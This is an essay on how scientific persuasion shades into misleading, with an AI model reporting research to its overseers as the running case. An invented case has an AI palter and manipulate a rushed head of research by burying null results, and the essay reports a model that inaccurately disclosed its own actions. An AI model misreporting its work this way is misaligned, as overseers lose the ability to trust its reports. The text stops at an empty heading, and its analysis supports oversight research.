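# Scientific Persuasion and the Skill of Misleading

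## Persuasion, manipulation and why the overlap matters

Scientific persuasion is the part of research that involves getting other people to accept a result. Researchers choose which findings to put first, which comparisons to show, how strongly to word a conclusion and which objections to answer in advance. Readers want most of this, since a paper that listed every measurement in the order it was taken would be nearly useless. But the same choices can leave a reader with a false belief, even when every number is right. This matters particularly for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now write up research for the people who decide how much to trust those systems.

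In an invented case, an AI system at a software company is testing a training method meant to make a code-writing model leave fewer security holes in its programs. It trains the model with the method, then tests the model on three sets of programming tasks. The share of programs with a hole falls from 12% to 7% on one set and doesn't change on the other two. The system writes an eight-page report on the experiment. The head of research has an hour to decide from the report whether to use the method on the company's next model, and can't rerun any of the experiment.

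Decisions like hers are becoming routine. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). This means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In the same month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

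### The terms

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses the term deliberately broadly, to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. The eight-page report is persuasion, whether honest or misleading, as long as the system wrote it to convince the head of research of a view.

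Rational persuasion openly engages the other person's reasoning with evidence and argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. A writer persuading the head of research this way would put all three results in one table on the report's first page, argue that the set that improved is closest to the programs customers write, and say what further result would count against the method. The head of research might still reach the wrong conclusion if the argument about customers is bad, but she would have what she needs to find the fault.

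Manipulation works by subverting or bypassing that reasoning. Suppose the system has learned that she skims the back pages when a deadline is close. It delivers the report an hour before the deadline and puts the two flat results on page seven, among forty rows of other figures. (Definitions differ on whether manipulation must be hidden or harmful.)

Lying is stating something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. It would be a lie to write in the report that holes became rarer on all three sets. Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, the report might read: "We tested the method on three sets of tasks. The share of programs with a hole fell from 12% to 7%." Both sentences are accurate, so a fact-checker going line by line would find nothing to correct, but most readers would assume the fall was an average over the three sets.

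Strategic deception is deliberately causing a false belief in someone in order to reach a goal. Lying and paltering are both strategic when they serve such a goal. The system deceived strategically if it wrote those two sentences because it earns a reward whenever the company adopts one of its methods, but it made a mistake if it wrote them because it mixed up two columns. The text would be the same in either case, so reading it can't settle which happened. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which carries the original Wall Street Journal story, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about the actions it took. This is close to the invented case because it concerns a system's account of its own work, but a wrong account does not by itself establish that the system had a goal in giving it.

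Researchers draw some of these distinctions differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and therefore of persuasion. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of how AI agents influence one another, treat deception and persuasion as separate categories. In their scheme, persuasion works through arguments and framings rather than lies, while deception feeds the target false information. Paltering fits this scheme badly because it produces a false belief, as deception does, but does so by framing true statements. Their graders count a statement as false if the documents in the scenario contradict it, so they would not count the two sentences about the three sets of tasks as false.

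An evaluator is anyone, human or AI, who judges a piece of work, such as a peer reviewer or a head of research reading a report. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

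A careful reader can raise objections of that sort from the written argument. Missing evidence is harder to object to, because the reader has to know that it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on internal data that outsiders do not normally see. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what they covered as far as it could, so its readers know roughly what is missing, whereas the head of research reading a paltering report does not know that anything has been left out.

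An overseer is an evaluator who also decides whether an AI system can be trusted and what it may do. METR's verdict in May was an opinion about a document, whereas OpenAI exercised oversight when it decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release. Overseers seldom see more than a small fraction of the raw record. According to Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, which Raj reports, about 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any time, and a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 were passed up to humans. People depend on monitors and written reports to learn about the rest.

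### Ability and willingness

If a model refuses to write the paltering version of the report, that shows it is unwilling, but shows almost nothing about how good the report would have been. Tests of persuasion can easily conflate a model's willingness to try when asked with what it can do when it tries.

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published automated tests of persuasiveness to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen language models. Some tests involved honest advocacy and others manipulation, such as playing a con artist who talks another model into donating money. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across the eight tests that gave reliable scores. The mean rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two tests and last on another.

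Refusals account for part of this disagreement. The researchers scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that moved nobody, and then recomputed the rankings without refusals. Refusals had lowered the agreement by about a quarter, and they occurred mostly on the manipulation tasks, which the more capable models often refused. Both scoring methods are legitimate. Counting refusals as zero measures a model's performance in ordinary use, while excluding them measures its performance when it complies. An overseer who wants to know whether a system *could* mislead her needs the second figure, because a low score on the first may only reflect refusals. Most of the disagreement remains when refusals are excluded, though, so the type of task seems to matter at least as much as refusals do.

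Frequent attempts to manipulate people also do not necessarily succeed. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model, Gemini 3 Pro, to use particular manipulative techniques in pursuit of a covert goal. In another they gave it the covert goal without telling it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive. They counted how often the techniques appeared and separately measured how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used the techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed. Counting manipulative phrases in a system's reports would therefore be a doubtful way to measure how much the reports mislead.

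Willingness to manipulate also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that could be measured once. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found no stable tendency to manipulate across the environments it tested. When manipulation meant misrepresenting future actions, it depended mainly on the rewards for it and the user's tolerance of it. When it meant making claims that distort the truth, which is closer to the case of a research report, the difficulty of the manipulation mattered most. If that pattern holds more widely, some of the restraint evaluators see in such settings could be a lack of skill, and it might not last as the skill improves.

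### The argument

The worry about AI systems that do research comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier research requires convincing sceptical experts.
2. Convincing them takes skill at modelling their doubts, selecting evidence and framing it.
3. The same skill supplies much of what it takes to mislead an overseer.
4. So a system may not become highly useful in research while it is still unable to mislead.

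The conclusion is only about ability, and a system could be able to mislead people without ever doing so. But overseers could no longer trust a useful system on the grounds that it is too clumsy to fool them. They would have to rely on evidence about its willingness to mislead, or on checking its work, and both are harder to obtain than simple incompetence.

The premise that frontier research requires convincing people fails if most of the value lies in work that no one has to argue for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. Engineering can often be checked with tests, without persuading anyone, so a system could be very useful there even if it wrote terrible reports. People might also take the system's raw results and do the convincing themselves. But someone still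 has to believe that the tests measure the right thing, and a supervisor who gave only a high-level prompt has seen less of the work than someone who did it.

Even if experts do need convincing, the evidence could convince them with little skill in presentation. They will accept a large effect that three other groups have reproduced, however badly the paper is written. And much of what looks like modelling a reader's doubts may be knowledge of the subject. When the system adds a check that the test problems did not leak into the training data, it answers a doubt that every competent reader shares. To do that, it needs to know the field, and perhaps nothing about the head of research. Selecting evidence for her in particular, with her habits and deadline in mind, is a different skill, and the argument holds only if research trains something closer to that.

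The argument depends mostly on the step from convincing to misleading. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, supports this step by listing persuasion among the components of carrying out a deception, and it mentions selective framing of evidence and concealment of contradictions. This classification does not measure how much of the skill transfers, however. Smith and colleagues hold that deception takes "qualitatively different competencies", namely working out what the target cannot verify and keeping a false story consistent. An honest author needs these less, because the logs will agree with a paper that reports what happened. A lying author has to consider whether the logs, the code or a reviewer's later questions could expose the lie.

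Paltering, or misleading with true statements, complicates that reply because the palterer has no false statement to maintain. If the head of research asks about the other two sets, the system can point to page seven. It still has to judge what she will fail to check, but much of the other skill it needs is selection and framing, which honest authors routinely use. So the premise may hold for paltering but not for sustained lying. How much of the worry would then remain depends on how well a palterer can mislead someone who asks direct questions.

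The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. A system could have "much of" what misleading takes and still lack the hard part. It may also become useful before it can mislead, because convincing a sceptic of a true and well-supported result could take much less skill than convincing her of a false one. Whether a system can mislead someone also depends on who that person is and how they can check its claims. A report that misleads a reader with an hour to spare may not mislead one who can rerun the tests on all three sets.

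## How a research paper persuades

Whether frontier research requires convincing sceptical experts depends partly on how researchers convince them, much of which happens in papers. Suppose the AI system in the invented case writes an honest paper about its training method. The paper's readers are now specialists in code security, rather than one head of research with an hour to spare.

### From the introduction to the last objection

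In the introduction, authors try to make readers want the result before they see it. The linguist John Swales set out the usual sequence in 1990 in his Create a Research Space model, which the UMass handout *Typical Research Genre Structure* summarises. Authors show that a topic matters and review earlier work on it. They then point to a gap in that work, or dispute it, and present their own study as the remedy. Even the opening claim of importance helps to persuade. Kelly (2018) explains in *The CARS Model* that the writer is asking readers to accept that the study belongs to a significant or well-established area.

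The choice of gap also determines what counts as success. If the system writes that nobody has found a training method that works on the kind of program customers write, the fall in security holes on that kind of program fills the gap. If it writes that nobody has found a method that works on every kind of program, the same experiment fails, because two of the three sets of tasks didn't improve. Both gaps could be real. To choose well, an author has to know the literature and which of its open questions readers care about.

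Authors then choose a main result to feature in the title and abstract. Hyland and Jiang, in *‘Our striking results demonstrate …’*, attribute the growing emphasis on main findings partly to readers, who have too much to read and look for whatever bears on their own work. Choosing well means predicting which finding will matter to those readers and still hold up once they've read the rest of the paper.

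The order of the figures often differs from the order of the work. The fall in holes might come first and the two flat results third. By then a reader half believes in the method, so she takes the flat results as a limit on where it works. If she had seen them first, she might have taken the fall for a fluke. Ordering figures well is much like teaching, because the author has to know what readers will ask after each figure and answer it with the next one.

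Each claim also needs wording of the right strength. Hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", withhold full commitment to a claim, while boosters, such as "clearly" and "prove", express certainty. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, counted both in 240 papers from eight disciplines. Hedges appeared 14.5 times per 1,000 words and boosters 5.8 times. A hedge leaves expert readers room to dispute an interpretation, and they may resist a claim less when it challenges their own work cautiously.

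Hedging was most common in marketing papers (20.0 per 1,000 words) and least common in mechanical engineering papers (8.2). Hyland thinks engineers and scientists still try to persuade, but prefer to make their claims seem to follow directly from the results. A physicist told him that it was "more convincing" to tie decisions about findings closely to the results.

Hedging well requires knowing how sure to be, but authors don't always express the confidence they actually have. A sociologist told Hyland, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." Hyland counted words without checking them against the evidence, so we can't tell from his figures how common this mismatch is.

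A statement of limitations can win trust too. If authors volunteer that results on two sets of tasks didn't improve, readers have some reason to think they would have admitted other problems. To write such a statement, authors must know thoroughly where their work is weak, and they would need the same knowledge to hide those weaknesses.

Hyland treats anticipating readers' negative reactions as central to academic persuasion. A specialist might suspect that the training method only taught the model to write shorter programs, which have fewer places for a hole. The system can answer her in advance by also reporting holes per thousand lines. To do this, it has to predict how an expert reader will think, including which other explanation she'll think of first. But it also has to make a new measurement, which could have counted against the method. Predicting objections can therefore improve the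 research as well as its reception.

### One trial, three abstracts

The choice of headline is easiest to isolate in medicine, where researchers have several standard ways to express the same result. In an invented trial, 10,000 people with no history of heart attacks take either a new drug or a placebo for five years. A heart attack occurs in 100 of the 5,000 people on the placebo (2.0%), compared with 70 of the 5,000 on the drug (1.4%).

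One paper might report the relative risk, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on the placebo. Here it is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.70.

> In a five-year trial with 10,000 participants, the drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 30%.

Many readers will expect the drug to be powerful. A reader who guesses that one person in five would have a heart attack without it will expect it to prevent a heart attack in 6 of every 100 people, but in the trial it did so in 6 of every 1,000.

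Another team might report the absolute risks and the difference between them.

> Over five years, 2.0% of participants on the placebo and 1.4% of those on the drug had a heart attack, a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

This reader will expect very little from the drug, since 98% of people avoid a heart attack without it. She may even expect too little, because the same difference would mean 6,000 fewer heart attacks if a health service gave the drug to a million similar people.

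A third team might report the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug for one of them to benefit. It is 1 divided by the absolute difference, so 1 / 0.006, or about 167.

> Doctors would need to treat about 167 people for five years to prevent one heart attack.

Readers of this version will probably think about cost. At $200 a year per patient, preventing one heart attack costs about $167,000.

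All three abstracts are accurate, and a team could have a good reason to choose any of them. The 30% figure is the most useful one for a doctor whose patients have a much higher risk, if the drug reduces their risk by the same proportion. At a starting risk of 10%, the doctor would need to treat only about 33 people to prevent one heart attack. But only the abstract with both percentages lets a reader work out the other two figures. An author who wants readers to judge for themselves can include those percentages whatever the headline is.

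All three teams could also have reported the uncertainty, which a reader won't guess from "30%" alone. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from about 5% to 48%, so the true benefit could plausibly be tiny.

### Why scientists write this way

The biologist Peter Medawar argued in a 1964 BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, that the standard form of a paper misleads even when its facts are right. He said authors pretend to have collected facts with an empty mind and to have wondered only afterwards what they mean, when in truth they start with a hypothesis that determines what they observe and ignore. He wanted the discussion to come first, so that readers would know what the authors had hoped to find and could be more suspicious of results that matched.

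The philosopher Michael Strevens views tidy papers more favorably. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he argues that modern science depends on a rule that only empirical evidence counts in published argument. Scientists may privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or fits their religion, but they must leave those reasons out of their papers. Under this rule, ambitious scientists try to win arguments by gathering ever more detailed data. Strevens and Medawar disagree less than they seem to, because scientists could say what they expected to find and still argue only from the data.

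Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, described persuasion as recruiting allies. In *Science in Action* (1987), he showed how authors surround a claim with citations, instruments and data so that a doubter has to dispute all of them at once. A determined doubter eventually needs her own laboratory, and most readers give up or accept the claim well before that. Latour declined to explain a claim's acceptance by its truth. If he was right about how persuasion works, a well-funded laboratory could make a wrong result very expensive to challenge.

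Mercier and Heintz (2014), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, are more hopeful about one-sided argument. In their view, people mostly look for reasons that support what they already believe and check those reasons carelessly, but judge other people's reasons well. If so, one-sided papers do little harm, because each author argues hard for an idea and readers reject the bad ideas.

The disagreement about whether rhetoric helps or harms is largely about how well readers can check a paper. Mercier and Heintz's filter works only if readers can examine the reasons they are given, and most of Latour's readers lack the resources to do so. A rival group with the same equipment can examine them, while the head of research with an hour to spare is closer to Latour's readers. Even a capable reader can filter only the reasons she sees, and Strevens's rule doesn't stop authors from leaving out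 results (selective reporting).

### What promotional wording achieves

Most attempts to measure persuasion in science count promotional words, which a computer can find easily. Hyland and Jiang searched 360 papers from four disciplines for about 400 such words. The rate rose from 130.4 per 10,000 words in 1965 to 155.0 in 2015. Most of the rise came from biology and electrical engineering, which had started well below sociology and applied linguistics. The most common words were mild ones such as "important", "very" and "new", so the totals are a poor measure of outright exaggeration.

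Promotional wording has its best chance to matter in grant applications, because the work is not yet done and reviewers have little but the proposal to judge. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 3,210 to two American public agencies. They counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in each proposal. These words made up about 1% of a typical proposal. At the foundation, an increase of one percentage point was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. After adjustment for the applicant's record and features of the text, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% at the low end of promotional wording to 21% at the high end.

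The study can't show that promotional words caused proposals to be funded. Applicants with better ideas may write about them more enthusiastically, and proposals with more promotional words did score higher on a measure of novelty. But that measure had no statistical link to funding at the foundation, so it doesn't seem to explain the result. The foundation's applications also date from 2015 to 2022, before most applicants could have a language model add such words. If everyone can now add them easily, they may no longer give any applicant an advantage.

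The association is smaller for published work. In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same word list to 136,615 abstracts from *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Papers with one percentage point more promotional words in the abstract, about two words on average, received 9% to 14% more citations a year. But promotional wording alone accounted for very little of the variation in citations (an R² of 0.015, where 1 would mean all of it).

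Word counts don't account for the fact that papers with stronger results have better grounds for strong words. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) tried to separate the strength of the wording from the strength of the results. It used a language model to extract the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A model then used that material to write 30 new abstracts for each paper, each in a different style, some cautious and some grand. A judge model compared the original abstract with each new one and picked whichever of the two made stronger claims.

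The researchers turned these wins and losses into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each abstract has a strength π, and the chance that abstract A beats abstract B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). The score is the logarithm of π. All the abstracts for a paper describe the same results, so a high score means that the authors claimed more than most of the invented writers did. In a check with human annotators, the majority agreed with the judge model in 88.4% of comparisons.

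Bold abstracts had no visible effect on peer reviewers. The correlation between the style score and the average review score was −0.015, indistinguishable from zero. Among papers with similar review scores, though, one more point on the style score was associated with about 24 more citations. One more point on the review score was associated with about 89 more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to reviewers assessing the whole paper, while wider audiences often see only the abstract. The null result could also arise if researchers oversell weak papers more, because the weakness of those papers could hide a real benefit from bold wording.

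Machine learning abstracts have also become more promotional. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, another leading conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. The rate rose more slowly outside machine learning, and the gap widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. That timing is only suggestive, but Qiu and colleagues have more direct evidence. They estimated that language models wrote 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of ICLR abstracts from 2024 and 2025, and 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. Two thirds of their 30 styles produced stronger claims than the human-written originals, and cautious styles were much harder to elicit than bold ones.

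AI readers may also reward different writing from human ones. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that NeurIPS abstracts had become harder to read by every classical readability formula they tried, such as those based on word and sentence length. But six language models rated the same abstracts as about equally readable until 2022 and easier to read afterwards. The researchers did not have people rate the abstracts, so it isn't clear which measure is closer to human readers' experience.

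### How much of research success depends on persuasion

Together these studies suggest that wording matters least to the readers who look hardest at the work. It goes with success in grant applications, where there are no results yet, and with citations, many of which come from people who have read little beyond the abstract. It shows no relation to the scores of reviewers who have the methods and results in front of them. The studies used different measures and none of them was a controlled experiment on real reviewers, so this is a tentative reading. But it counts against a version of the first premise in which frontier research rewards a talent for impressive prose. (A mathematician whose proof a computer has checked needs even less of that talent.)

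The premise holds in a narrower form. Counting strong words misses most of what an author does to convince an expert, such as choosing which research gap to address, ordering the evidence, and adding a measurement that answers an objection. If careful reviewers respond to these choices, an AI system that learned to satisfy those reviewers would learn mainly which checks experts expect to see, rather than which adjectives to use, and could also learn which checks they don't think to request.

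## How a selection of true results misleads

Readers judge a result partly by how they think its author got it. One success in one attempt is good evidence and one success in ten may be weak evidence, but an author can report either in the same words. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, gives the size of the difference.

### One significant result, out of how many?

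Suppose that before seeing any evidence, the head of research thinks the training method has a 50% chance of working (her prior probability). The report then describes one statistically significant improvement. At the usual significance threshold, a useless method has a 5% chance of producing one by luck. Suppose a method that works has an 80% chance of producing one (the power of the test).

Out of 1,000 such methods, 500 work, and 400 of those produce a significant result. The other 500 are useless, but 25 of them produce one anyway. So 400 of the 425 significant results come from methods that work, and her probability after reading (the posterior) should be:

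0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.400 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94

Now suppose the system tested the method on ten sets of tasks and reported only one set, on which the improvement was significant. To keep the sums simple, assume that the method works on all ten sets or on none, that luck on one set has no bearing on luck on another, and that the system reports a significant result whenever it has one. A useless method misses on all ten sets with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it gets at least one hit with probability 0.40. A method that works is almost certain to get at least one (1 − 0.2¹⁰). The posterior is then:

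0.5 × 1.00 / (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.71

If she takes the reported set for the only one, she will be 94% confident when she should be 71% confident, although every sentence she read was true. The gap widens with the number of sets:

| Sets tested | Chance that a useless method gets at least one hit | Probability that the method works, given one reported hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.94 |
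| 3 | 14% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52 |

Even 0.71 is too high unless a good method improves every set. If it improves only one set in ten, and the system picks at random among its hits, the probability that the reported improvement is real is about 0.50.

She would usually have learned much more from the hidden results than from the reported one. In the original case, the system tested three sets and one showed an improvement. Under the same assumptions, a method that works shows exactly one improvement with probability 0.096, and a useless one does so with probability 0.135. If she saw all three results, her probability that the method works should fall from 0.5 to about 0.41. The paltering version, which mentions only the improvement, could raise it to 0.94.

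P-hacking is trying several analyses until one is statistically significant, then reporting it as if it were the only one. A researcher might drop the outliers, then switch to another measure of success, then look only at long programs. If the analyses were independent, the chance of a false positive within k attempts would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which gives the middle column of the table. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

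A standard remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of analyses. With ten analyses, each has to meet a 0.5% threshold, and the chance of at least one false positive drops back to about 5%. But a reader can apply this correction only if she knows how many analyses were run.

### When silence counts as bad news

Readers can partly defend themselves against selection by drawing conclusions from what an author leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

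Suppose the salesman holds a certificate that grades the product from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows he has it. A salesman with a 10 will show it. The buyer can then infer that a silent salesman has at most a 9, so a salesman with a 9 does better to show his certificate than to let the buyer assume a lower grade. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. The economist Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion at about the same time, by essentially the same argument.

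If the head of research knew that the system had tested three sets, she could infer from a report on only one that the other two went badly, so paltering would gain the system nothing.

The argument fails when she doesn't know what the system ran. Milgrom noted that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who has no news.

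For example, suppose a second test is equally likely to come out well or badly, and the head of research thinks there is an even chance that the system ran it. The report doesn't mention a second test. Either the system never ran it (probability 0.5) or it ran the test and got a bad result (0.25), so the chance that it is hiding a bad result is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. If she thinks only one system in ten would run such a test, the chance is about 5% and she will barely notice the omission. She has to be equally suspicious of an honest system that never ran the test.

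Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to the position of a reader with limited time. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This buyer isn't fooled, but learns less than they would from full disclosure. The inference also depends on knowing how many facts there are, because the three most favourable out of four are much better news than the three most favourable out of a hundred.

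### A slanted test and a fully informed reader

An author can gain from choosing the test even when the reader knows exactly how it works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome to a judge. The example's numbers apply equally well to a medical study.

Suppose a reader thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of working and will adopt it if that probability reaches 50%. A researcher wants her to adopt it whether or not it works. Without a study, she won't. With a perfect study, she would adopt it only when it works, which is 30% of the time.

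The researcher can do better with a less accurate study. It is always positive if the treatment works, but also 3/7 of the time (about 43%) if the treatment is useless. Out of 100 treatments, all 30 that work test positive, and so do 30 of the 70 useless ones. A treatment that tests positive therefore has a probability of exactly 30/60 = 0.5 of working, and she adopts it. The researcher gets the treatment adopted 60% of the time, twice as often as with the perfect study.

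She correctly believes that a positive result means an even chance that the treatment works, but the study is worthless to her. She makes the correct decision for 70 treatments in 100 (30 adopted and 40 rejected), and she would have done equally well by rejecting them all without reading anything.

Selective reporting can produce nearly the same study. If a researcher measures ten outcomes and reports only whether any was significant, a useless treatment gets a positive report 40% of the time. A reader who starts with a 0.3 probability that the treatment works, and knows about the ten outcomes, moves to 0.52 after a positive report, and she adopts the treatment 58% of the time. If she thinks the researcher measured only one outcome, she moves to 0.87. The researcher could then measure a hundred outcomes and persuade her almost every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no form of communication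 can persuade a rational reader more often than their optimal study does, so an adoption rate above 60% in this example would mean that the reader had misunderstood something.

Their model assumes that the researcher can't distort or conceal the outcome. They think medical trials come close to this, since researchers must register a trial's design before they enrol anyone. The result also holds if the researcher may withhold the outcome, as long as the reader knows which study took place and can verify any claims about it. She then treats silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does.

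Designing such a study requires knowing the reader. If her prior is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same positive result raises it only to 0.44, and she never adopts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) analyses the problem for a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but doesn't know the judge's prior. The second premise of the argument says researchers need to be skilled at modelling a reader's doubts, but the same skill can also help an author find the weakest evidence the reader will accept.

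### Passing on only real studies

Someone who does no research can still mislead people by choosing which studies they see. In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this tactic in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to find out whether it could work without help from lobbying or the popularity of smoking.

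In the simulation, scientists compare an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Those who favour the new treatment keep testing it, and all the scientists use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own and their colleagues' results. Policy makers at first doubt the new treatment, and they hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result but shows the policy makers only those in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time.

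Small studies often produce true results that favor the worse treatment. If a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%, the new one will look worse in about 26% of studies with ten patients. The share is about 13% with 100 patients and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

In many settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. The propagandist had less success when the treatment's advantage was larger, when studies had more patients and when policy makers consulted more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often helped the propagandist if each policy maker still consulted the same number, because a larger field produces more results that are misleading by chance.

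A propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the favourable ones, which works best when the studies are tiny. If a new treatment has a true success rate of 55%, one study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour it. A propagandist who opposes the treatment could instead run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 failures. Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results was often more effective than producing new ones this way. Sharing is also cheaper and harder to discredit.

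The policy makers in the simulation are more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. They update correctly on each result but don't account for why the propagandist chose to send it. They may also count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers prevented double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern remained. The researchers suggest that policy makers could discount evidence from a source that may be filtering it, but warn that some rules that seem sensible lead to lasting polarisation. The simulation is therefore good evidence about readers who take each result at face value, but weaker evidence about those who suspect the source.

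Selection can do harm without any intention to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. Selective sharing also seems common on social media. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the Dangers of Misrepresenting Scientific Evidence Online* describes an analysis of five million tweets about masks. People on both sides amplified some studies and disparaged others, but the analysis doesn't show how many readers changed their minds as a result.

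The simulated propagandist needs hardly any skill, only access to results that the readers don't see and a rule for sorting them. This complicates the argument's third premise, that a system skilled at convincing experts has much of what it needs to mislead an overseer. A system that wrote clumsy reports could still mislead the head of research if it decided which runs she heard about.

### When selection helps the reader

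An author who selects results must know something the reader doesn't, and the selection can convey some of that knowledge to the reader. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) works out when a reader gains from such selection. In its model, the evaluator knows how the researcher selects evidence, and she discounts it accordingly.

In one example, a treatment improves health by either 0 or 1 point in each of two cities, with equal probability. An evaluator wants to know the average effect across both cities. Each patient starts with a health of 0 or 1, also with equal probability. An honest researcher treats one patient in one city and reports that patient's final health, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A selective researcher treats one patient in each city and reports only the better outcome.

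| Reported outcome | Honest: how often | Honest: expected effect | Selective: how often | Selective: expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 44% | 0.71 |

A selective report of 0 is very informative, because it means that both patients did that badly. A report of 2 becomes more common and is slightly weaker evidence. Whether the evaluator gains overall depends on how large an effect she needs to justify adopting the treatment. If she needs 0.60, she adopts after a 2 from either researcher, and on average she does better with the selective one, because that researcher has run twice as many tests. If she needs 0.70, she does worse with the selective one. If she needs 0.73, she would adopt after a 2 from an honest researcher but never from a selective one, so both she and the selective researcher lose. Di Tillio and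 colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The researcher would like to promise not to select, but cannot make the promise believable.

Other kinds of selection have different effects. A demanding evaluator is worse off if the trial runs in a city where the researcher already knows the treatment works. She can be better off if the treatment goes to a patient who is already healthy, because a real effect then shows up more often as an outcome of 2, which no patient can reach without a real effect. Di Tillio and colleagues call these results illustrative because their model has only two possible values for everything.

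The benefits also depend on the evaluator making the right correction. Degan, Li and Xie tested a version of this game in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Participants playing researchers selected evidence as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory they should sometimes have lost. This may be because the evaluators discounted the evidence too little.

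### What a reader needs to know

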